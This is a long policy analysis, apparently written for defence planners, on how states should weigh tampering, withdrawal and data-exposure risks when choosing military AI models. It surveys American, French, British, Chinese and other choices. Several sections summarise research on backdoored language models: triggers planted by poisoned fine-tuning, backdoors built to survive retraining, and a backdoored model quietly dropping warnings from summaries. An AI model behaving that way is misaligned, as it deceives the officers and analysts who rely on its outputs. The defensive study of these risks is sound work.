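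How much weight the ministry should give a warning depends on how often it would hear one about a clean model. Suppose a model has a 4 per cent chance of having been tampered with, and genuine warnings surface for half of all tampered models. If rivals plant false warnings about one clean model in ten, a warning raises the chance to 17 per cent. If they plant them about half of all clean models, the chance stays at 4 per cent and the warning is worthless. These rates are invented, but whatever the real ones are, rivals will start more rumours once they know that the ministry drops models because of them. A claim that includes a trigger is different, because the ministry can test it for itself.

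### Several rivals

The two-by-two game has one rival, with enough money for only one investment. A very rich rival can afford both, so it doesn't need to guess which model the state chose, and keeping the choice secret doesn't help the state. If the state suffers only the larger of the two losses, it should choose the trusted model and lose 40 instead of 70.

Rivals may also differ in what they can do. Suppose the stronger model comes from a company in country A, so only A can subvert it, while country B can only try to outperform the state. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the total danger that comes from A. Against B alone, the stronger model is always better. With both, the expected loss for any $t$ up to two-thirds is

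$$\alpha(70-60t) + (1-\alpha)(10+30t)$$

This falls as $t$ rises if $\alpha$, A's share of the danger, is more than one-third, and rises with $t$ otherwise. So if A accounts for less than a third of the danger, the state should use the stronger model and accept the risk. If A accounts for more, the two-thirds mix is still best. A country that mainly fears a neighbour with no AI industry could therefore reasonably field a Chinese model that it would be unreasonable for Taiwan to field.

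If a second rival might find and use the first rival's backdoor, the backdoor is less likely to last, so the first rival should use it sooner. Axelrod and Iliev leave cases with more than two holders to future research.

All this assumes that everyone judges the odds correctly. Earlier papers modelled a game between a chip maker who may hide a malicious circuit and a buyer who tests for it. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (2017) builds on them and shows that the outcome can change when the players misjudge probabilities. A ministry that has just read about a spectacular act of sabotage probably misjudges them too.

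### An ally with its own interests

The result that announcing the odds does no harm comes from games in which the two sides want opposite things, but it sometimes holds in other games too. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines when a guard's best announced mix is also a best secret one, including cases where the attacker's gains don't mirror the guard's losses. With an ally, openness can even help, because the state may be able to influence what the ally does.

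One of Conitzer's examples can be read as a negotiation over supply between a state and an ally. This version uses new labels but keeps his numbers, listing the state's gain first and the ally's second.

| | Ally attaches conditions | Ally supplies freely |
|---|---|---|
| State relies wholly on the ally's model | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| State keeps a domestic fallback | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the ally does, the state gets 1 more by relying on it completely than by keeping a fallback. The ally knows this, so it attaches conditions to its supply, and each side gets 1. If the state visibly commits to a fallback, the ally does better by supplying freely, and the state gets 2. The state does better still if it commits to keeping the fallback in only 51 per cent of its units. The ally still slightly prefers to supply freely, so the state gets 3 from the units that rely on the ally completely and 2 from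 the rest, an average of 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49.

A weaker domestic model can therefore be worth having even if the state hopes never to rely on it, but the ally has to believe the commitment. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that a defender gains a reputation for a particular mix of choices only if the other side observes those choices over time before acting. Regular unit exercises with the domestic model would be more convincing than a statement in a strategy document.

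An ally's power to cut off an AI model also resembles the resources in Axelrod and Iliev's model. They give the example of China, which controlled 97 per cent of world rare-earth exports in 2010 and halted them after Japan detained a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China could not use the same threat so effectively again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important. An American government that reasoned the same way would save the power to withdraw a model for a serious dispute. But governments don't always reason that way, as the shutdown of June 2026 showed, and France reacted to it much as Japan and the others had reacted to the halt in exports.

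### A rival with the same choice to make

The rival's forces need models too, and may not trust the best ones either. Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, reports that Russia is using American-built AI for drones, cyberattacks and fake news. The table therefore applies to Russia too, with the United States as the rival that might subvert or withdraw the model.

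Suppose the rival's own caution, or its dependence on foreign models, weakens the threat of being outperformed and halves the trusted model's loss from 40 to 20. The best secret mix then uses the trusted model six times out of seven and has an average loss of about 18.6, compared with 20 for openly choosing the trusted model. Secrecy is hardly worth the trouble in this case, and openly choosing the trusted model is a good option. If the rival has the best models in the world and doesn't hesitate to use them, the original 40 may be too low.

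When both sides run the same open-weight model, each can practice attacks on its own copy, and an attack that works on one copy probably works on the other. A rival therefore has to protect its own copy before it attacks, and the other side may notice the fix. If each side instead has a backdoor in the other's systems, a crisis becomes more dangerous, because each has a reason to go first. Each knows that if the other moves first, the search that follows could expose its own backdoor.

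## Ways to reduce the trade-off

A ministry can run the stronger model on its own machines, negotiate better terms of supply, retrain the model or limit it to certain jobs. It can also build a model with allies. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Tampering | Withdrawal | Exposure | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run foreign weights on isolated computers | Same chance, less damage | Very low for the copy in hand | Low | Rules out models that suppliers only host |
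| Escrow or guaranteed access | No change | Lower for accidents and bankruptcies, little help against a deliberate cut-off | No change | None while supply lasts |
| Retrain a foreign base model at home | Somewhat lower, unless the attacker planned for it | Low once held | Low on isolated machines | Often a gain on the ministry's own tasks |
| Confine the model to checkable work | Same chance, less damage | No change | No change | Its full advantage on every other task |
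| Train a model with allies | Fairly low if the partners watch the training | Low if each partner gets a copy | Low | Probably some months behind the leaders |

### Running foreign weights on isolated computers

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* calls open weights the most governable arrangement for a state, because no vendor can take away weights the state already holds. This is a good argument about the risk of a vendor withdrawing its model, but it doesn't address tampering. Even on a sealed network, where it can't send files to its maker, a backdoored model can still leave a warning out of a summary.

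A closed model can run this way too, if the supplier agrees to install it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing in which Anthropic said that the Pentagon had the chance to test its models before deploying them, and that the company could neither see nor shut down the models afterward. If that is true, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during an operation, although it still decided what the model would refuse and whether to supply the next version.

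Holding the weights also gives testers more to examine. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers fine-tuned small models to answer questions such as what the capital of Peru is. They poisoned some of the training examples so that a set phrase made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Without the phrase, the model still got about 88 per cent of questions right, so ordinary testing showed nothing unusual. The study finds that a tester can read the trigger from the fine-tuned weights, which a customer with only hosted access never sees.

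The loss in capability comes partly from the network. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an American official who says that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform didn't let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference would be larger than most gaps between models. A ministry should therefore compare candidate models as they would run on its own restricted network.

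Isolation can fail because new data and software updates still have to be brought into the system. The Stuxnet worm, for example, probably reached Iran's isolated centrifuge controls on removable drives.

### Escrow and guaranteed access

In an escrow arrangement, a third party keeps a copy of the weights and hands it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Buyers of ordinary software have long used escrow for source code.

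Escrow works much less well against a government order, because the escrow agent has to obey the law too. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the Biden administration's short-lived plan of January 2025 also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time, and that the legal authority behind it remains. An escrow agent in California might therefore need a licence to release the file when Washington was least willing to grant one. Storing the copy in the ministry's own country would avoid this, but the supplier would have to send its most valuable asset abroad in advance and trust the host to guard it. If the supplier encrypts the copy and keeps the key, the ministry still can't use the model without the supplier's help.

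Like any stored copy of a model, one held in escrow becomes outdated and needs chips to run. A ministry that relies on escrow should therefore rehearse a release, including loading the model and using it for real work.

To protect itself against a foreign government's orders to restrict access, a state needs a promise from that government. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend standing assurances like those for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access stops. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented and set by the AI companies case by case. A state is in a better position to negotiate if it has something the United States needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML, the leading maker of machines that produce advanced chips.

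Such assurances mostly prevent accidental loss of access. In the earlier example of a model hosted by an ally, suppose they cut the chance of losing access from 3 to 1 per cent when the two governments agree (these figures are also invented). The overall risk of losing access then falls from about 5 to 3 per cent in a war against a common enemy, but only from 31 to 30 per cent in a war against a neighbour the ally supports.

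### Retraining a foreign base model

A ministry can retrain a model to suit its own language and tasks, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost single-digit millions of dollars. Whether retraining also removes hidden behaviour depends on how the attacker planted it.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether backdoors survive several rounds of clean fine-tuning of the kind an ordinary user might do. Common types of backdoor lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness, but one the team designed to survive retraining kept more than 99 per cent. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions, then retrained the model to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time, and the model sorted articles almost as accurately as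 one retrained from a clean base (91.55 against 91.68 per cent).

A backdoor that works 40 per cent of the time is still dangerous if the enemy can repeat the trigger. With five independent attempts, it would work at least once 92 per cent of the time.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), from the French institute Inria and the defence company Thales, reports a more promising method. The team studied six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, each containing several backdoors. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the backdoors still worked after further training on about 84 million tokens of clean text. Teaching the model to ignore one known trigger, however, also weakened some of its other backdoors. When the team removed a backdoor that switched the output to German, one that switched it to French mostly stopped working too. Two backdoors that made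 the model print a fixed sentence largely survived the removal of other kinds.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors and then remove them, which might also disable unknown ones. A ministry could try this on any model it holds, but it couldn't tell whether the method had worked, because measuring the effect on a backdoor requires knowing its trigger. This retraining would therefore justify lowering the estimated tampering risk a little, but not enough to treat the model as domestic.

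### Limiting the model to work someone can check

Some results are much easier to check than to produce. When a model is used to find flaws in software, an engineer can check each result by running the input that is supposed to crash the program. When it is used to plan deliveries, ordinary software can confirm that no lorry is assigned to two places at once. A ministry can use a less trusted model for such work and get most of the benefit of its extra capability, as long as the checking tools don't come from the same source as the model.

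The check covers only what the model produces. A model that reports nine real flaws and conceals a tenth passes every test an engineer can run on the nine. Summaries have the same weakness, because an analyst can't see what is missing without reading the originals. Suppose analysts re-read a random 5 per cent of the messages, and a backdoor suppresses ten important ones. They have only a 40 per cent chance of re-reading even one of the ten. (These numbers are invented.)

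Checking also takes time, and people do less of it when a model is usually right. A ministry can measure how well its staff check by occasionally inserting known errors into the model's output and counting how many they catch.

### Keeping final authority outside the model

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, March 2026) extends the idea of checking to the whole system. It defines decision sovereignty as the state's control over which outputs may inform which actions, which model gets each task, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it records and who approves the result. Wei and Shu argue that a state can control all of these while renting the model.

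Their design has six layers, and only the models may belong to a supplier. The table's example, an intercepted message about a convoy leaving port, is invented.

| Layer | What happens to the message |
|---|---|
| Input and provenance | Software records the source, its reliability and any uncertainty |
| Analytical models | One or more models return a summary or a list of options, never a command |
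| Orchestration | State-owned software chooses the model and turns to another if the first is unavailable |
| Constraint and review | The ministry's own rules send anything that could lead to a strike to a senior reviewer |
| Authorisation | A designated officer approves or rejects the action |
| Audit and rollback | The system logs the model version, prompts and human decisions, so that staff can trace an error and restore an earlier version |

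The models are replaceable because each one's output is converted to a common format before any other software uses it. The rules on escalation and forbidden actions are kept outside the supplier's prompts and filters, so replacing the supplier doesn't remove them. Wei and Shu also want a degraded mode for when no approved model is available. They propose that buyers test whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. Allies could use different models and still work together if their systems share formats for provenance, logs and approvals.

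Wei and Shu state that the proposal is conceptual, and nobody has tested it. They also keep their internal methods secret, so outsiders can't build the exact system and try to break it.

The design would probably help most with withdrawal. It helps less with tampering, because an officer with final authority could still approve an attack on the basis of a doctored summary. It also can't undo a refusal trained into a model. It can only send the request to another model, which has to be good enough for the job. Wei and Shu themselves warn that staff may gradually come to expect only what the main supplier allows.

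### What a dependent state can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski argue against training a leading model domestically because the costs keep rising. Since 2016, the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 2.4 each year. At that rate, a budget that covers one run this year would cover about two-fifths of one next year. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars, and arranging its power supply takes years. The state would also need researchers with experience that few people outside the leading companies have.

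Controlling where models run is much cheaper than matching the leader's spending. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state would need tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work, and tens of millions a year for staff who can test and adapt the models. The state would still depend on foreign chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent had a foreign partner, usually American.

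Allies could share the cost of training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized states otherwise face a choice between dependency and weakness. By its figures, the European Union has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and all states other than the United States and China have about 10 per cent between them, two-thirds of China's share. Chinese companies train models a few months behind the best, so pooling has some chance of working, but the 10 per cent is spread among many owners who already use it for other things.

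*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead proposes a partnership led by the United States, which countries would join to get access to advanced chips. That would produce a stronger model but leave the United States with much of the power to withdraw it. Any pool has a smaller version of this problem, because a partner that opposes a member's war could block its access. The partners can prevent this by agreeing to give each member a full copy of the weights at delivery. A joint project also gives a rival more engineers to recruit, though engineers from several countries would be watching one another.

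Woodward and Rogoyski combine these measures into a layered strategy in which a state negotiates access to the leading models, runs what it can on domestic computers, stores open weights as a backup, pools resources with its neighbours, trains specialists and maintains basic cyber security. They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback, and to practise switching to it. An interruption like the one in June 2026 would then reduce what a force can do but not stop it from operating.

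Their advice is for governments and infrastructure operators in general, and part of it suits armed forces poorly because one of the two producer states is China. A force that might fight China can store a Chinese model, but it can hardly rent one from a Chinese host.

The strategy also calls for producer states to make their promises credible, with satellite navigation as a warning. In response to American control of GPS, Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its own system, and China built one too. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and expect similar duplication in AI if allies can't rely on American assurances.

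### Assigning models by function

A ministry will usually do better to choose a model for each function, because no single remedy suits every task. This example assumes a mid-sized American ally whose likely enemy has its own AI companies.

| Function | Dominant hazard | Sensible option | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Exposure | Strong allied model in a government-approved cloud | Held open-weight model, or ordinary office software |
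| Intelligence summaries | Exposure of sources | Allied model on isolated machines, with a second model reading a sample | Older held model, with analysts reading priority messages |
| Cyber defence | Withdrawal, including refusals during an attack | Strongest allied model, with an exemption from its safeguards agreed in advance | Stored open-weight model and the chips to run it |
| Targeting support | Tampering | Trusted model, held, with every step of its history inspected | Previous approved version, then manual procedures |
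| Nuclear warning | Tampering, and errors that nobody has time to catch | No model in the warning chain | Existing sensors and officers |

Office workers can fall back on basic tools. After the Pentagon ordered staff to stop using Claude, some went back to searching large datasets with Excel, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). This was slow and annoying, but it did not put any battle at risk.

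In cyber defence, the fallback can cover most of the daily work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that sorting logs, ranking patches and reviewing code don't need a leading model. Losing the allied model would mainly affect the more demanding work of finding unknown flaws before an enemy does. If the stored model comes from a rival's company, the unit should use it only for findings that an engineer can reproduce, and never to investigate that rival.

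Targeting support needs the strictest inspection because there may be only seconds to question a result. The inspection has to include any borrowed image encoder and the compressed version of the model that runs in the field. In the earlier nuclear warning example, even the trusted model's expected loss was greater than its benefit. The ministry could still use a model for maintenance records, on machines not connected to the warning displays.

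These functions are hard to keep apart in practice. According to Anthropic, the American military was already using one model, Claude, for several of them, including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said that Claude had no connection to weapons. But Maven, the platform through which many analysts used it, supports both intelligence analysis and targeting. A summary by a less trusted model can therefore influence a strike if an officer pastes it into a target file. Each output needs a label naming the model that produced it, and staff should check the output again before using it for a more dangerous function.

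Every extra model needs its own tests, approvals and trained users. A small ministry might manage with three: a hosted allied model for office work and cyber defence, a held allied model for intelligence, and a thoroughly inspected one for targeting. A mix like this also makes it harder for a rival to know where to invest.

### When to reopen the decision

The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the best public evidence of how long switching models takes. A source close to Palantir, which runs Maven, told Scientific American that installing a new model was simple, but security reviews and retraining people take months. In March 2026, Joe Saunders, who heads the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild prompts and workflows it had made with Anthropic's coding tool.

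The actual switch was faster than that. Vincent reports that on 10 September, eight days after the 180-day deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and Maven had moved months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre.

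Michael had an interest in presenting the move as a success. The Pentagon was also under strong political pressure to finish and had several American suppliers ready to step in, so a ministry with fewer alternatives should probably allow more than seven months. DoorDash, however, estimated at most six months for its most deeply embedded model. Michael called relying on one model a mistake. The defence company Lockheed Martin, which had not relied on one model, expected minimal disruption, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

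Switching time limits how often a ministry should react to new models. Let $g$ be the extra benefit per month from the new model, $s$ the months the switch takes, $C$ its cost and $T$ the months until the ministry expects to replace the new model in turn. Switching is worthwhile if

$$g\,(T-s) > C$$

Take some invented figures, where $g$ is 3, $C$ is 12 and $T$ is 9 months. If the switch takes six months, the gain is 9, which is less than $C$, so the ministry should wait for a later model. If it takes one month, the gain is 24 and the ministry should switch. A force that needs six months to approve a model, and starts again whenever a better one appears, may never field a new model.

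The ministry should respond faster to a failed security test, even though the flagged model may well be clean. It can immediately move targeting and other tasks where failure would do great harm to the fallback model, and keep using the flagged model for office work while it investigates. It should also rescan the models it already uses whenever a better scanner appears, because the old scanner may have missed problems that the new one can find.

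The ministry should re-estimate how likely the two governments are to disagree in each crisis when their alliance changes, which could happen after an election, a dispute over arms sales or a new security treaty. A firm new guarantee might justify using a more capable hosted model that the ministry had previously rejected.

The worst time to switch models is just before an operation. Kahn, who studies how people come to rely too much on machines, warns that operators will keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. But a quarrel with an ally may force a switch with little warning. If the ministry has one month's notice and switching takes six, the force has no approved model for five months. A fallback that is already approved and regularly used in exercises could take over within a day or so. Without one, the ministry has to start switching while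 the alliance still looks sound to avoid a gap, and that is when funding is hardest to get.

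## What states have chosen and why

The United States has banned one Chinese company's models from its armed forces. France is buying from a French supplier, Britain uses both domestic start-ups and American partners, and the Chinese military has used both American and Chinese open-weight models. Governments mostly explain these choices by saying they want to control supply and data.

### The United States

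The American defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, bans DeepSeek by name. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to remove from the department's systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. The ban also covers AI from companies that High Flyer funds or owns at least 20 per cent of. The section forbids contractors to use such AI for defence contracts, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces its text. The act separately bars intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions*.

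For other Chinese developers, the act only requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance against their models, and contractors have to comply only if the Secretary issues it. A contractor barred from using DeepSeek V4 Pro can still use Kimi K3 or Qwen until the Secretary issues guidance against them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a general ban on AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which is broader than the statute's wording.

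It is odd that the act stops at DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer when Congress wrote it. In Booz Allen's tests, Alibaba's Qwen showed a far larger rise in security flaws than DeepSeek's when the customer was the American government. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, is on a Commerce Department list of companies that face export restrictions, and the House Homeland Security Committee devoted an annex of its November report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

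The Secretary can also waive the ban case by case, for research, testing, military operations or "mission critical functions". A waiver for testing makes sense, because an army should study the models its opponents use. But the last two grounds could let the military use DeepSeek in work where tampering would do the most harm. The Secretary must reduce the resulting risks, but the act doesn't specify how.

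Other measures go further, though Congress hasn't passed the broadest of them.

| Measure | Where it applies | Which models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Defence department systems and work on defence contracts | DeepSeek and High Flyer; other Chinese developers if the Secretary decides | Law |
| Homeland Security order, October 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek, including inside other companies' products | Issued |
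| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal IT systems | All models from foreign adversaries | Bill |
| House chairmen's proposal, November 2026 | Federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions | All models developed in China | Recommendation |

The Homeland Security order closes a gap that the defence act may have left open. Section 1532 of the act covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, so a contractor that had retrained DeepSeek's weights could argue that the result was its own model. Anysphere sold a retrained Chinese model under its own name. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order covers third-party products that use DeepSeek. The order leaves private companies and individuals free to use DeepSeek. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)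 quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, asking Congress to go further and pass his No Adversarial AI Act.

The House chairmen's 12 recommendations include the proposed ban on Chinese AI models in federal contract work, according to Smalley. The chairmen argue that Washington has twice acted too late against cheap Chinese technology, citing Huawei's equipment and drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The drones had spread to federal agencies, police forces and power companies before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

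The chairmen also expect China to supply models less generously. They say that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

A wider ban would do the United States little harm where hosted American models can do the work. It would do more harm where a contractor needs to hold the weights, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The chairmen seem to recognise this, since their recommendations include an American open-weight programme. Their investigation also examined whether American policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on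 the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Congress could add a wider ban to the next defence act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had each passed a version of the act, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

American practice is hardest to reconcile with American policy in how the government treats suppliers and allies. NSPM-11 requires that no company be able to switch off the government's AI. A week after the president signed it, the Commerce Department's order cut off allied governments from two American models. Chatham House's *AI and National Security* (2026) notes that the government also gave Anthropic a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. The defence act, by contrast, left the treatment of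 most Chinese developers to the Secretary's discretion. Seventeen former officials from both parties warned that the court ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon will "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

### France

France's armed forces ministry set up an AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024. It had just over 100 staff at the start of 2025 and planned to have 300 by 2026. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA* gives the agency's aim as continuously deploying the best solutions for the ministry while maintaining French sovereignty. This stated aim covers both capability and sovereignty, but it doesn't include a rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

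In practice France has favoured its domestic supplier, Mistral. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that AMIAD signed a memorandum with the company in March 2025 and that a three-year framework agreement followed in December. The agreement gives the armed forces and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). Inside Telecom's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* quotes a statement in which Mistral says it will fine-tune models on defence data and run them on French infrastructure, with "full control over critical data and technologies".

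France has chosen a domestic model on machines it controls, which greatly reduces the risk of exposure and removes the need for Washington's permission. Because its three-year agreement is with a supplier and not just for a single model, it can expect newer versions during that time, while a state that downloads open weights can only hope for another release. The drawback is that the French forces now depend heavily on one company, Mistral, and an attacker had already reached its customer software by May 2026.

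How much capability France gives up depends on how it uses the models. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) describes GenIAI, a platform that the ministry launched in late 2024 for translation, summarising documents and administrative work. More than 100,000 people have used it. It uses computing capacity that the ministry installed on its own internal network, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices*. A model some months behind the leading ones can do most of this work well. The gap would matter more if France relied on the same supplier to find unknown software flaws.

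French sovereignty is much weaker in hardware. The ministry's Asgard supercomputer, which RSIS calls Europe's most powerful for defence AI, runs under French control, but the American company Hewlett-Packard designed it and it uses Nvidia chips. The ministry acknowledges this dependence. For now it wants strict data security when it deals with foreign companies, and in the long run it wants European hardware. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) promises "technological independence", but RSIS concludes, more accurately, that France may achieve operational autonomy for its military without full independence. This is still a sensible compromise, because installed chips would keep working for years if Washington stopped selling them to France, whereas access to a hosted model can be cut off in an evening.

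### Britain, NATO and Switzerland

In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, Britain promised to innovate "at a wartime pace". A separate government plan sorts computing into three tiers: machines the state owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and machines abroad that belong to foreign partners. Chatham House describes both documents. The tiers are useful for sorting military work, because where the machines are and who owns them determine much of the risk of exposure and withdrawal.

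British spending supports domestic companies as well as foreign ones. City AM's *UK defence chief* reports that the Ministry of Defence gave 13 start-ups contracts worth up to £4 million each, partly to create new British defence companies. The total of at most £52 million can pay for useful applications but not for a British rival to the leading models, because a cluster of 100,000 chips for training one costs billions. In September 2025 the government also announced a partnership on military AI with Palantir, the American company that runs Maven.

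NATO made a similar choice, announcing in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven from Palantir for its operational command. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for the alliance. Shared software like this can limit members' choices, because the alliance's platform might not accept the model a country has picked. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* points out that working together requires common standards, and that whoever sets them will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces.

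A state without a leading AI industry can build its own command-and-control platform, as Ukraine did with Delta. ECFR argues that commentators underrate Delta when they credit particular drones for Ukraine's battlefield progress in 2026. Building the software that connects sensors, maps and models is a much smaller job than training a leading model, and it lets the state change models without replacing the platform.

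The Swiss army was more cautious about Palantir than NATO was. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine *Republik* reported that an internal army assessment had advised looking for alternatives. Army staff thought that American authorities might gain access to the data and that the army would depend on Palantir's specialists. Palantir disputed the magazine's account. Switzerland is neutral and outside NATO, so it also gives up less by using different software than an alliance member would.

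The legal part of the Swiss worry has a clear basis in the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which allows American authorities to compel US-based companies to hand over data, even data stored abroad. Chatham House finds concern about the act growing even among allies, and a Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 that foreign legal claims put the country's control of its data at risk. A contract that keeps data on Swiss or Canadian soil therefore doesn't fully protect it if an American company can reach it, but keeping the data on an isolated machine that the company can't access would.

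Germany's national AI strategy, first published in 2018, calls for AI "Made in Germany" or at least in Europe, though Chatham House presents its motives as mainly economic. The German restrictions that Chatham House mentions concern China's DeepSeek, which faces bans from German app stores over data protection. The data protection concern is a reason to avoid the hosted app, but it has little bearing on a copy that a ministry runs on its own computers.

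### South Korea and other middle powers

South Korea has the most ambitious stated aim. It announced a $75 billion investment in June 2025, and its lead strategist called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of an AI system depends on a foreign company or government. He described the technology race between the United States and China as "neo-imperialism". The government had already restricted DeepSeek on its computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks.

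Most Korean developers build on foreign models, often Chinese ones. The strict rule that eliminated Naver applied only to entrants in one state competition, so the defence ministry would need its own rule to keep Chinese base models out of its contractors' products.

India has a similar gap between ambition and practice. One official wants a national defence model despite the capability gap, but Chatham House finds that India's broader AI strategy concentrates on health care, agriculture and the country's many languages. Chinese models are also starting to power Indian academic research, according to Ryan Fedasiuk's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026). India may well have to recruit the developers of its military model from laboratories that use Chinese models.

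Singapore's national AI programme went further and chose Alibaba's Qwen as its foundation, according to Fedasiuk. The programme is civilian, and Singapore has much less reason than India to expect a war with China. A country in that position can reasonably accept a Chinese base model and spend its money on local languages. But if its armed forces later adopt the national model, they will be using a base model that officials chose for civilian reasons.

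Israel is unusual among middle powers because security dominates its AI strategy, which includes investment in military robotics and autonomous warfare. Yet a unit of its defence ministry relied on cloud and AI services rented from Microsoft for its intelligence work until the company disabled them in 2025.

### China

China's rules favour domestic models. Chatham House attributes this to security, by which it means regime stability, public safety and control over data and the use of models. It says ChatGPT doesn't operate there because of concern about what foreign models might say, although OpenAI also blocks Chinese users. In a new report quoted in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that "Beijing wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications",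 partly to strengthen its military and to withstand foreign pressure. The committee is not a neutral observer, but the aim it describes is much the same as South Korea's.

The Chinese military has nevertheless used foreign models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from several institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Science, had built a tool called ChatBIT on an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use and the company called this use unauthorised, but could not stop it. The evidence was a research paper, so ChatBIT may never have reached a military unit.

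By 2025 Chinese military interest had shifted to DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. It also reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek. Together with the reports of DeepSeek in military hospitals, this suggests that the Chinese forces used an American model while domestic ones were weak and switched once domestic ones were good enough. The break-even rule supports the same choice, because a smaller capability gap strengthens the case for the trusted model. However, two reports about tenders and research papers are weak evidence about a whole military.

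China's independence has about the same limit as France's. Reuters also found that the Chinese military and its suppliers were still seeking Nvidia chips, including types that the United States bars them from buying. If the American agencies are right about distillation, much of the knowledge in the domestic models that Chinese forces now trust came from Claude, GPT and Gemini.

### European independence from American models

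Some Europeans put a model's origin first. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) argued in a 24 November brief that "European Allies need to be able to implement AI in defence without the US". It is particularly concerned with advanced models, because forces will use them to coordinate attacks and other operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. ICDS wants European states to deploy military AI faster and build an entire European AI industry.

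Its reasoning goes beyond the fear of a shutdown. NATO members had begun to agree on principles for the responsible use of military AI, and Europeans assumed that American weapon systems would keep complying with them. ICDS argues that the second Trump administration dropped many of those concerns to compete with China. Washington now puts speed first and rejects regulatory limits, while Europeans care more about safety, transparency and accountability.

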